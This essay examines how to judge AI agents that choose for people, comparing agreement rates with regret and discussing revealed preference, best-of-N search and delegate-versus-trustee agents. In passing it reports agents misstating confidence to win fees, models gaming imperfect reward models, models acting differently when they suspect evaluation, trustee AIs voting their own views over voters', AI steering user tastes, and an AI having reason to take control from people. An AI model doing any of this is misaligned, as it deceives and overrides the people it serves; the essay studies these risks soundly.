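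*Norms at a Price* recommends making forbidden options unavailable instead of relying on the AI to refuse them. For example, a shopping agent might have a payment card that rejects nonrefundable tickets and anything above $200. The agent's preferences could still affect which $150 jacket the person gets, but they couldn't lead to a $500 purchase.

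## Does agreement on tested menus protect the person elsewhere?

A high agreement rate applies only to the kinds of menu that were tested. Unlike a spending cap, it does not limit what one bad choice can cost the person.

### Agreement and regret

Regret measures how much worse the AI's pick is than the best option on the menu:

Regret = u(best option) − u(AI's pick)

Here u is the person's utility, in dollars for example. Regret is zero if the AI picks the best option or one that is equally good. If we assume for now that the person always picks the best option, only mismatches can cost them anything, so

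Average regret = (1 − A) × average cost of a mismatch

The agreement rate, A, supplies only the first of these two factors.

Suppose two agents each make 1,000 purchases for someone. The first agrees with the person 99% of the time, so it makes ten mistakes. Nine of them cost $2 each, and the tenth is a $1,500 nonrefundable ticket for the wrong week. The second agrees only 80% of the time, but each of its 200 mistakes is choosing a slightly worse brand, which costs the person 50 cents. The first agent's mistakes cost $1,518 in total and the second's cost $100.

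The first agent would be better only if its average mistake cost less than 20 times as much as the second's, and here it costs about 300 times as much. But a tester who drew 100 of these purchases at random would probably prefer the first agent, because 90% of such samples would not include the flight.

### A hit rate and a payoff from the same experiment

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, measured a language model's predictions by how often they were right and by how much payoff was lost when they were wrong. In their game, a user can do a task alone, which is worth 0.50 after subtracting the effort, or pay an AI agent 0.10 to try it. The user then gets 1.00 if the agent succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent knows whether its chance of success is 85% or 15%. It reports one of these to the user but can lie, and it earns the fee only if the user delegates.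 The model gpt-oss-120b played the agent, and the user was a computer program that chose the option with the higher expected payoff.

In one version, the researchers asked the model how likely the user was to delegate after each of the two reports. They counted a prediction as right if both probabilities were within 0.10 of the true ones. The model was right 66.7% of the time, while giving the best single answer in every situation would have been right 73.0% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, but by this measure the model's predictions appear no more useful than that fixed answer.

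The researchers also calculated that the model earned 18.1% less than it could have. Only 39% of this shortfall, or about 7% of the available earnings, came from wrong predictions. The rest came from the model failing to act on its own predictions, which a hit rate doesn't measure. Arghal and colleagues rely on the payoff measure because a hit rate counts a harmless miss the same as one that changes the decision.

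Those figures were the agent's earnings. The user has the opposite problem, because the hit rate looks better than the payoff. In the main version of the game, the model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks, where it was justified, but also on 56% of hard ones. If 80% of its tasks are easy, as for the more capable agents in the game, its reports are true 87% of the time. A user who believed every report would therefore make the right decision about delegating 87% of the time, yet would lose about 27% of what an honest agent would have gained them in one round. The loss is large because the user loses 0.45 on average by delegating a hard task, but misses out on only 0.25 by not delegating an easy one. The researchers put the loss at 68% over two rounds, averaged across different levels of trust and including less capable agents.

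The study used a simulated user and didn't compare an AI's choices with a person's own. But the two measures would diverge in the same way for any agent whose mistakes vary in severity.

### One misplaced option

A mistake that rarely affects choices from short menus can be disastrous on a long one. Suppose a person ranks 1,000 holidays. The best is worth $1,000 to them, the next $999, and so on down to $1 for the worst. An AI ranks them in the same order, except that it puts the worst holiday first.

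Of the 499,500 possible pairs of holidays, only 999 include the worst one, so the AI and the person agree on 99.8% of pairs. A random menu of k holidays includes the worst one with probability k/1,000, and the AI picks it whenever it is there. Their agreement rate on such menus is therefore

A = 1 − k/1,000

On the full menu they never agree, and the AI books the worst of all 1,000 holidays.

A second AI makes the opposite mistake by ranking the best holiday last and the rest correctly. It disagrees with the person whenever the best holiday is on the menu. The best holiday appears as often as the worst, so the two AIs have the same agreement rate at every menu length. But when the second AI disagrees, it picks the next best holiday available.

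| Holidays on the menu | Agreement (both AIs) | Average regret, worst ranked first | Average regret, best ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | $1 | $1 |
| 10 | 99% | $9 | $1 |
| 100 | 90% | $99 | $1 |
| 1,000 | 0% | $999 | $1 |

The first AI's average regret is k − 1 dollars. When the worst holiday is on the menu, the best of the others is worth an average of 1,000 × (k − 1)/k dollars more than it, and multiplying this by k/1,000, the chance that the worst holiday is on the menu, gives k − 1. The second AI's average regret stays at $1 because longer menus include the best holiday more often but also offer better substitutes for it.

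A tester who used only pairs couldn't tell these two AIs apart by either measure, and might not notice anything wrong, because each AI would get a perfect score on 300 random pairs 55% of the time.

### Why searching finds the mistakes

An AI choosing from a long menu will often score every option and take the highest. An option whose score is too high is more likely to be chosen than one whose score is too low, so the chosen option tends to be overrated. A long menu will probably include a badly overrated option that beats all the good ones, while a short menu probably won't.

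A longer search also turns up better options, so it can help or harm. Suppose an AI draws options at random from a huge catalogue. One option in 1,000 is worthless, but the AI gives it the highest possible score. The AI scores all the others correctly, and their values are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. This AI agrees with the person on 99.8% of pairs, as did the AI that misplaced one holiday.

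| Options searched | Chance of picking a worthless one | Average value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $500 |
| 10 | 1% | $900 |
| 30 | 3% | $939 |
| 100 | 10% | $896 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $367 |

The average peaks at about 31 options. After that, the AI loses more by finding worthless options than it gains by finding better ones.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this can happen to language models that search through their own answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt, a scoring program called a reward model rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one. The reward model only approximates a response's true quality. Regret is the difference in true quality between a high-quality comparison response and the one the user gets. An agent that scores every product in a shop does much the same thing, with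 the person's utility as the true quality.

The researchers proved that no method of choosing can guarantee low regret just because the scores are accurate on average. For any method, there is a case in which regret is at least

¼ × √(C × E)

E is the average squared error of the scores over the responses the model typically writes. C measures how rare good responses are. If there is one ideal response, C is 1 divided by the probability that the model writes it. The result holds when C is at least 16.

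In the holiday example, each option is equally likely, so C is 1,000. Suppose the AI's scores are exact except that it overrates the worst holiday by $1,000. Its typical error (the root mean square) is only about $32, but the formula multiplies this by the square root of 1,000, also about 32, and divides by four, which gives $250. So however the AI chooses, there is some case with equally accurate scores and equally rare good options in which it loses at least $250, a quarter of the scale. With 100 equally likely options and the same typical error, the figure would be $79.

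This is a worst case, and many real scoring errors will be less harmful. But the theorem assumes the tester knows the average squared error, which gives some information about the size of the AI's mistakes. An agreement rate provides less information, because even a rate of 99.8% is compatible with mistakes of any size.

### Limiting the harm

The simplest protection is to search less. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can do as well as any method if N is well chosen and the model writes good responses often enough, but that it gets worse beyond a critical N. In one experiment on school-level maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the reward model's ratings of the chosen answers kept rising, so a developer who watched only the ratings would have missed the decline.

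Longer searches also bring diminishing returns, even when the scores are perfect. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that, when options' values follow a bell curve, the expected best of N grows no faster than the square root of 2 log N. On average, the best of 10 options is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Going from 100 options to 1,000 adds only 0.7 standard deviations, but it can make the search almost ten times as likely to include a rare, badly overrated option.

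Another protection is to favour high scores without always taking the highest. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper limit on the regret of best-of-N that grows with the largest scoring error, so a single bad score can matter more than the average error. The softer rule reduced the harm in the paper's experiment with a weak reward model.

In the holiday example, if an AI picked at random from its top 50, it would book the worst holiday 2% of the time. Its average regret would fall from $999 to about $44, but its agreement rate would rise only from 0% to 2%. An AI with a perfect ranking, however, would lose about $25 on average by using the same rule. If the person has time to look, showing them the top ten would be better still, since they would ignore the worst holiday and take the best.

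Huang and colleagues' own method applies pessimism, the principle of distrusting high scores that have little evidence behind them. The method limits how far the search can favour responses that the model would rarely write. They prove that its performance doesn't get worse as N grows, and that no method can guarantee lower regret in their setting. An agent shopping for a person could follow the same principle by marking down products unlike anything the person has bought before, but it would sometimes reject something new that the person would have loved.

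### From the test to real use

An agent in use may face the tested menus in different proportions, which can change its agreement rate, and it may also face menus that the test left out.

Some untested menus will be rare and have high stakes. An agent that buys groceries every week may one day have to choose a health insurance plan. If one choice in 1,000 is that important, a random sample of 300 choices has a 74% chance of containing none of them. An agent that got all the important choices wrong and everything else right would still agree with the person 99.9% of the time. The remedy is to test important choices separately, with made-up menus if necessary, and to report their agreement rate separately.

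Other menus will differ in kind from the tested ones. Park and colleagues, for example, could not have told from their survey results that detailed personal material would fail to improve predictions in games played for money.

Sellers can also change the options in response to the agents. If they discover that something sways an agent, as badges did in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, they have a reason to add it to more products. In the catalogue example, suppose the share of worthless but top-scoring options rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Agreement on pairs falls only from 99.8% to 98%, but the agent's chance of picking a worthless option in a search of 100 rises from 10% to 63%.

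The agent may also behave differently outside the test, for example if it follows the person's preferences only when it expects someone to check. Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release trials, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic's audits linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little indication of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, it is harder to assume that an agent will choose in use as it did in the test.

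### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose an AI matches a person on all n menus in a test, and the menus are independent random draws from the ones it will face in use. If its true mismatch rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest mismatch rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper limit on the mismatch rate is therefore about 3% after a perfect score on 100 menus and about 0.3% after a perfect score on 1,000. A single mismatch raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

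Whether 3/n is low enough depends on the stakes. After 300 matches in a row, the AI may still make a mistake on 1% of menus. If a mistake can cost up to $5,000, average regret could be as high as $50 per choice. Lowering that bound to 10 cents would take 150,000 matches in a row, which no person could provide. If something outside the AI's control limited the loss from any mistake to $50, 1,500 matches would be enough, because the number of matches needed falls in proportion to the largest possible loss.

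The limit applies only to the kinds of menu that the tester sampled. The AI that puts the worst holiday first could easily match a person's choices on 300 random pairs. The calculated limit, disagreement on no more than about 1% of pairs, would be correct, but the AI would still choose the worst holiday every time it saw the full list.

### Where agreement rates are useful

Agreement rates are cheap, whereas measuring regret on every menu usually takes many more questions about prices or gambles.

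Small tests are also better at exposing a bad agent than at certifying a good one. Thirteen menus are far too few to show that an agent agrees with someone 95% of the time. But if a developer claims 95% and the agent matches the person on only 10 of the 13, the claim is doubtful, because an agent with a 95% agreement rate would match on 10 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. This assumes that the person is consistent enough for 95% agreement to be possible.

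Once a tester has found the mismatches, they can estimate regret more easily by asking how much money the person would want in return for accepting the AI's pick in each one. If the agreement rate on 100 menus is 80%, this takes only 20 extra questions, and the answers would distinguish an agent that buys slightly worse brands from one that books flights in the wrong week. They wouldn't show how large the regret would be on menus outside the test.

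An agreement rate is strongest as evidence about routine choices like the ones in the sample. Suppose a tester draws 300 items at random from a person's recent grocery shopping, shows an agent the same shelves, and finds that it picks the same product 285 times. The agreement rate is 95%, with a 95% interval from 92% to 97%. If a wrong product never costs the person more than $5, average regret is unlikely to exceed about 40 cents per item, as long as the shop and the person's tastes stay much the same. The $5 limit would not hold for someone with a nut allergy, so the agent would need a separate rule that blocks anything containing nuts.

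## Are the person's own choices the right standard?

If someone buys the wrong size of battery, an agent that buys the right size scores zero for that choice. This may be a flaw in the agreement rate, or it may be a proper way to respect people's own decisions. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about how much people's choices reveal about what they want.

### The case for trusting choices

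In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rid economics of utility, which most economists then thought nobody could measure. He wanted to derive the theory of demand from observable choices alone. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how the project instead produced better ways to find utilities. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that if a shopper's choices are consistent enough, some set of utilities would produce the same demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct those utilities from a finite list of choices. Economists now estimate utilities from some menus and use them to predict choices from others, as Ellis and Huang did with their economic model of lottery choices.

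Behaviourists think a preference is just a pattern in choices, so they can say what somebody prefers without settling how the mind works. Beck replies that preferences could be mental states defined by what they do, whatever they are made of, and that this view also leaves open how the mind works.

A second objection is that if preferring tea just means choosing tea, the preference can't explain the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation doesn't have to name a cause and can instead bring many separate choices under one pattern. Ross, in *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, defends standard economic methods using Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

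An AI agent also has a practical reason to trust people's choices over their descriptions of themselves, because people usually have to live with what they choose but lose nothing by describing themselves.

The other reason is autonomy. People are entitled to make choices that others think foolish. An agent that takes its user's choices as final doesn't need a theory of what is good for the user, and nobody at the company that built it gets to decide, for example, what the user should eat.

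### What the person believed

A choice depends on what the person thinks the options are. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would predict Sam's next meal badly.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need some access to people's minds, but only to describe the options. If we describe Sam's option as "what looks like avocado cream", the choice reveals a taste for avocado and the theory still holds. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but a tester who has only a list of products and picks would also have to find out what the person thought each product was.

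A tester may need to describe the options in a lot of detail to judge whether someone's choices are consistent. In another of Thoma's examples (2021), someone drinks coffee one day because they like the taste, and tea the next because they have an important meeting and want to stay calm. This person seems inconsistent if the tester records both menus as "coffee or tea", but consistent if the tester records the second as "coffee or tea before an important meeting".

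### The last apple

People also follow rules of good behaviour when they choose. Erna, the dinner guest who politely turned down the last apple, is based on a guest in an argument by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen's guest would take an apple if the basket held two.

A guest who takes nothing when there is one apple in the basket, but takes that same apple when there are two, violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, one of the basic consistency conditions in economics. The axiom says that someone who picks X when they could have had Y should never pick Y when they could have X. The guest's choices are still reasonable, because they like apples but don't want to be rude by taking the last one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's goals,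 values or norms.

A menu can also change what an option means. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) describes another of Sen's examples, in which a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea. The person would accept, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. They do so because they have learned something about the house where they would be drinking the tea, not because a decoy has distorted their judgment.

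Bossert and Suzumura show how to keep the standard theory by adding norms to it. They list every case in which a norm forbids picking a certain option from a certain menu, and require only that the person's pick be at least as good as the other permitted options. For the guest, the only entry on the list is taking the last apple. A preference for apples over nothing then fits both of the guest's choices.

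The method works if the observer already knows the norm. But Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of norms, including one that forbids every option except the one the person picked. With such a list, the person's choices fit any preferences.

An AI agent can make mistakes when it applies a person's choice in one setting to another. An agent that saw the guest refuse an apple at the dinner party might leave apples off the guest's weekly shopping. To avoid this, it would need to know why the guest refused, which the refusal alone doesn't show.

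### What people want and how they err

An AI that could predict everything a person would ever do would have an agreement rate of 100% on every possible menu. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even this AI couldn't work out from this behaviour alone what the person wants.

They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function, R, gives the value to the person of each action in each situation. The planner, p, is whatever turns those values into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The policy, π, is what the person would do in every situation. An explanation fits if

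p(R) = π

The AI knows the policy π and has to find both the planner p and the reward function R, which is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what they are. For any reward function, some planner produces π from it.

A person might eat sensibly by day and finish a bag of chips most nights. The table lists five explanations that all predict exactly this behaviour.

| What the person wants | How they choose |
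|---|---|
| Exactly what they do, at every moment | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore wants |
| The opposite of everything they do | As badly as possible |
| Good food and good health | Fairly well, with lapses at night |
| Bad food and ill health | The reverse of the row above |

Most people would accept only the fourth. When explanations fit equally well, the usual way to choose between them is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The first three consist of that program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fifth is the fourth with two minus signs added, so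 simplicity can't distinguish those two either.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the fourth explanation is probably longer than the first three, because it has to specify every bias and how strong it is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses the fourth explanation in a single character.

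An agent that made no assumptions about how people err could do very badly. Whatever it did, its regret would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function compatible with all the behaviour it had seen.

Inferring what a person wants from their behaviour requires an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The noise model in the life-stories study makes one by assuming that people follow their true preference on some choices and pick at random on the rest. This rules out the possibility that a person wants the opposite of everything they do. But it also treats any mistake that someone makes regularly as a preference, so it implies that the chip eater wants the chips.

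People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and their judgments often match. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share normative assumptions. They hope researchers can identify a small set of these assumptions to build into AI systems.

One of their suggestions is to look at how a person reaches a decision. For example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. These opposite aims lead to the same move. Someone who could see whether Alice was calculating the odds or studying Bob's behaviour could tell which aim she had, provided they understood what each step in her thinking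 meant.

In practice, everyday assumptions settle most questions about what a shopper wants, and nobody suspects that a shopper wants the opposite of everything they buy. But those assumptions don't settle whether someone who eats chips every night is happy with the habit or would rather stop, and an AI agent that buys their groceries has to act on one answer or the other.

### One more chip

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) start from a similar case. A guest at a party has eaten nearly all the chips, and the host must decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach.

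Their paper is about social media, where a company sees how long people scroll but not whether they are glad they did. In the model, each user has an impulsive self that reacts to the latest post and a thoughtful self that cares about how the time is spent. After each post, the thoughtful self is still interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when a post fails to hook the impulsive self, which each post does with probability p. If each post is worth v to the thoughtful self while its interest lasts, and the time could have been worth W elsewhere, the averages are

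Posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts the user wanted to see, and the second covers the posts they saw because they couldn't stop. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Interest lasts (q) | Post hooks the user (p) | Posts viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
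| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In each of the last two rows the user views five posts, but one visit is worth ten times as much as the other. A company that saw only the number of posts couldn't tell the two visits apart. If it kept making its posts harder to resist, viewing would rise until p reached 0.8, where a visit is worth nothing. Beyond that, the user would quit, and the company would have had no warning from the viewing figures.

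Behaviour can be a good guide in this model. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no posts are very hard to resist and all are about equally valuable, maximising viewing comes close to maximising the user's welfare. They compare such posts to salad, which a host can safely refill.

To find out which case applies, a company can ask users. If people say they wanted to see two posts but they saw five, the three extra posts imply a p of 0.75. It can also survey people after their visits. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop viewing.

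Kleinberg and colleagues count only the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind, and it is disputable. For example, some people plan an austere evening, don't stick to the plan, and are glad afterwards that they didn't.

### An AI that copies every lapse

An AI can get the highest agreement rate by copying a person's lapses. Suppose someone plans to have salad every night but orders fries when they work late, on 30 nights out of 100. An AI that learns this pattern orders fries on those nights and matches all 100 orders. An AI that always orders salad matches only 70, although it follows the person's plan every night.

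The more an agent learns about someone, the more faithfully it can repeat their regular lapses, because those lapses are predictable. Random slips don't cause this problem.

A tester could ask the person, at a calmer moment, which orders they would want an agent to repeat. Suppose they would still want the fries on 20 of the 30 late nights but would prefer salad on the other ten. The agent that copies everything then matches 90 of the 100 endorsed orders and the agent that always orders salad matches 80, so the copying agent leads by 10 points instead of 30. Reporting agreement with both the actual and the endorsed orders would show how much of an agent's score comes from choices the person would take back.

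### Delegate or trustee

Political theorists similarly ask whether an elected representative should be a delegate, who votes as the voters would, or a trustee, who votes for what they judge to be best. Edmund Burke argued for the trustee role in his 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to AI. An agreement rate gives a trustee a lower score than a delegate whenever the trustee's judgment differs from the person's.

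The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 varied American voters, each with a short biography. Four language models, including GPT-4o and a version of Claude Sonnet, then voted on policies on each voter's behalf. As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how good a yes or a no would be for that person in the short and the long term, and a formula combined the estimates into a vote. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning a voter.

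Experts largely agree on some of the policies, such as restricting carbon emissions. Support for that policy averaged 75% when the models acted as delegates and nearly 100% when they acted as trustees focused on the long term. On policies without expert consensus, acting as a trustee also shifted votes, towards the model's own view. Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. Across the contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its own view 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 57% and 72%.

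The shift was much larger for some voters than for others. The table shows how often votes on contested policies matched the model's own view, averaged over the four models.

| Voter | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19% | 62% |
| Independent | 78% | 81% |
| Democrat | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

For Republicans, the trustee must have reversed at least 43% of the votes that the delegate predicted, so the two agreed at most 57% of the time.

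Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off in which trustees make better decisions where experts agree and more biased ones where experts disagree. But on every policy with an expert consensus, the models' own views already matched the experts'. The trustees may therefore have replaced the voter's view with the model's in both cases. Testing policies on which a model disagrees with the experts would show whether its trustee decisions follow the experts' view or its own.

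The voters were also invented, so the study can't show how real people would have voted or whether the trustees served anyone's interests. The models are a few generations old, and newer ones may have different leanings.

### The worry about paternalism

A trustee may be wrong about what is good for someone, and even if it is right, the person may resent losing the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI which tried only to maximise a fallible person's true preferences would have a reason to take control from that person, because it could then prevent their mistakes. They add that their model cannot yet represent a person's interest in running their own life.

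Fulay and colleagues also warn that if millions of agents act as trustees and lean towards the same model's views, the company behind the model gains a great deal of power over decisions that used to vary from person to person.

A pure delegate isn't a satisfactory answer either, because it would repeat the person's mistakes, such as buying the wrong batteries. The objection to paternalism is weakest when the mistake is about a fact. Someone who orders the wrong battery for a torch wants the torch to work, and almost nobody would object to an agent that pointed out the error. The objection is strongest when the agent disagrees with the person's values. Lapses of self-control fall in between, and people can decide in advance how much help they want with them. Someone might tell an agent to refuse late-night orders of fries, or to ask once whether they are sure and then do what they say.

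Asking also helps show what the user wants. If an agent says that a battery won't fit and the user buys it anyway, that choice is much better evidence than the original order. Fulay and colleagues recommend that any system acting as a trustee tell its users so.

### When people's own rankings are unfinished

The person's stated choices may also be a poor standard because the person didn't finish making them. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 online workers to rank 50 small jobs, such as solving puzzles or answering questions about politics. The jobs started in random order, and workers could move as many as they liked.

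Fully sorting 50 jobs from a random order takes about 39 moves on average. The workers' final lists were only about 19 moves away from their starting order. Most workers put their favourites at the top and left much of the rest where it was. Business students who ranked 31 projects, one of which they would spend a semester on, also left their lists partly unsorted.

An AI compared with an unfinished list loses points for failing to reproduce a random order. The workers had also described in writing which jobs they liked and disliked, and a language model used these descriptions to estimate each job's utility. The model's rankings were closer to those of workers who had made more moves, as we would expect if unfinished lists caused some of the disagreement. But workers who put more effort into ranking may also have written better descriptions.

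Two days later, 704 of the workers returned for a better test. Each chose between up to three jobs without knowing where they came from. All three came from simulated markets in which 50 workers competed for 50 jobs:

- One used the workers' own rankings. Workers took turns in random order, and each got the highest job on their list that was still free.
- One used the AI's estimates. In effect, workers spent equal budgets of imaginary money on chances of getting each job.
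- One used a single job that each worker had applied for, with a random draw if several had picked the same one.

When workers in a market had different tastes, about 45% preferred the job from their single application, about 35% preferred the one from their own ranking, and fewer preferred the one from the AI's estimates. When workers had similar tastes and competed for the same jobs, the share who preferred the job from the AI's estimates rose substantially, and the share who preferred the one from their single application fell to about 30%.

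According to the paper's summary, people preferred the AI-based jobs when competition was high. The detailed results don't support this. The jobs based on workers' own rankings were the most popular in that condition, although the AI-based jobs came closer to them than they did with less competition. About 30% of people chose the single application, so no more than about 35% can have chosen the AI-based jobs.

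The AI's estimates and people's rankings also went through different methods of assigning jobs, so the results don't show how the estimates alone compare with the rankings. The AI's share may have risen because its method handles competition better. To compare the estimates and rankings directly, the researchers would have to run both through the same method. The AI also had part of the rankings to work from, because the researchers told it each worker's top choice.

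The second stage suggests a useful check on any agreement rate. When the AI and the person pick different options, the tester can later show the person both picks, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which they prefer. If the person often prefers the AI's pick, many of the mismatches were probably the person's errors or hasty answers.

### When the AI changes the choice

If the person sees the AI's pick before choosing, agreement can also rise because they have moved towards the AI. Suppose the two would have agreed on a share A of menus, and the recommendation wins over a share s of the cases in which they would have differed. If it never puts anyone off, the new rate is

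A + s × (1 − A)

If an AI would have matched a person's choices 60% of the time, and it persuades them to agree in a quarter of the other cases, the agreement rate is 70%. An AI that picks at random between two options, using no information about the person, also reaches 70% if it is more persuasive and changes their mind in 40% of the cases where they would have differed.

Even a small nudge can have this kind of effect. The nudges in Cherep and colleagues' shopping experiment made people about 10 percentage points more likely to pick a product. If an AI's recommendation had the same effect, an AI that recommended one product from each pair at random would agree with people 60% of the time instead of 50%. The experiment was small and didn't test recommendations from an AI, so 10 points is a rough guide at best.

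Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from the resulting purchases that they love the product. Their explanation of why a system might do this doesn't require bad intent. Suppose a video service can give someone evenings worth 5 points by their current tastes. If it instead shifts their tastes towards shows that are easy to supply, their evenings will be worth 4 points by their old tastes, but 200 if the new tastes are what they really want. If the system assigns a 1% probability to the new tastes being what the person really wants, the expected value of steering them is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 4, or about 6 points. This is more than 5, so the system will steer them.

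Influence isn't always harmful. A shopper who changes their mind because an agent points out a 14-hour layover is better off. Armstrong and Mindermann propose using regret to distinguish informing people from overriding them. An action counts as overriding if it leads people to choose badly by their own preferences. This test requires knowing those preferences, so the problem of inferring them from behaviour remains.

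The simplest remedy is to record the person's choice before they see the AI's. The tester can then show them the AI's pick, let them change their mind, and report agreement before and after. If agreement rises from 60% to 75% over 100 menus, the 60% measures how well the AI predicted the person's choices, and the other 15 points measure its influence. Asking the person about those 15 changes a week later, once the products have arrived, would help show whether they welcomed the influence.

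People who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so this method can understate the AI's influence. A tester can instead show the recommendation to a random half of the participants and compare the two halves' agreement rates.

Neither method detects slower effects. Someone who lets an agent do their shopping for a year may come to like what it buys, so even the choices they make alone would match its picks more often. To detect that, a researcher would need the person's choices from before they started using the agent, and a similar group of people who never used one to compare them with.
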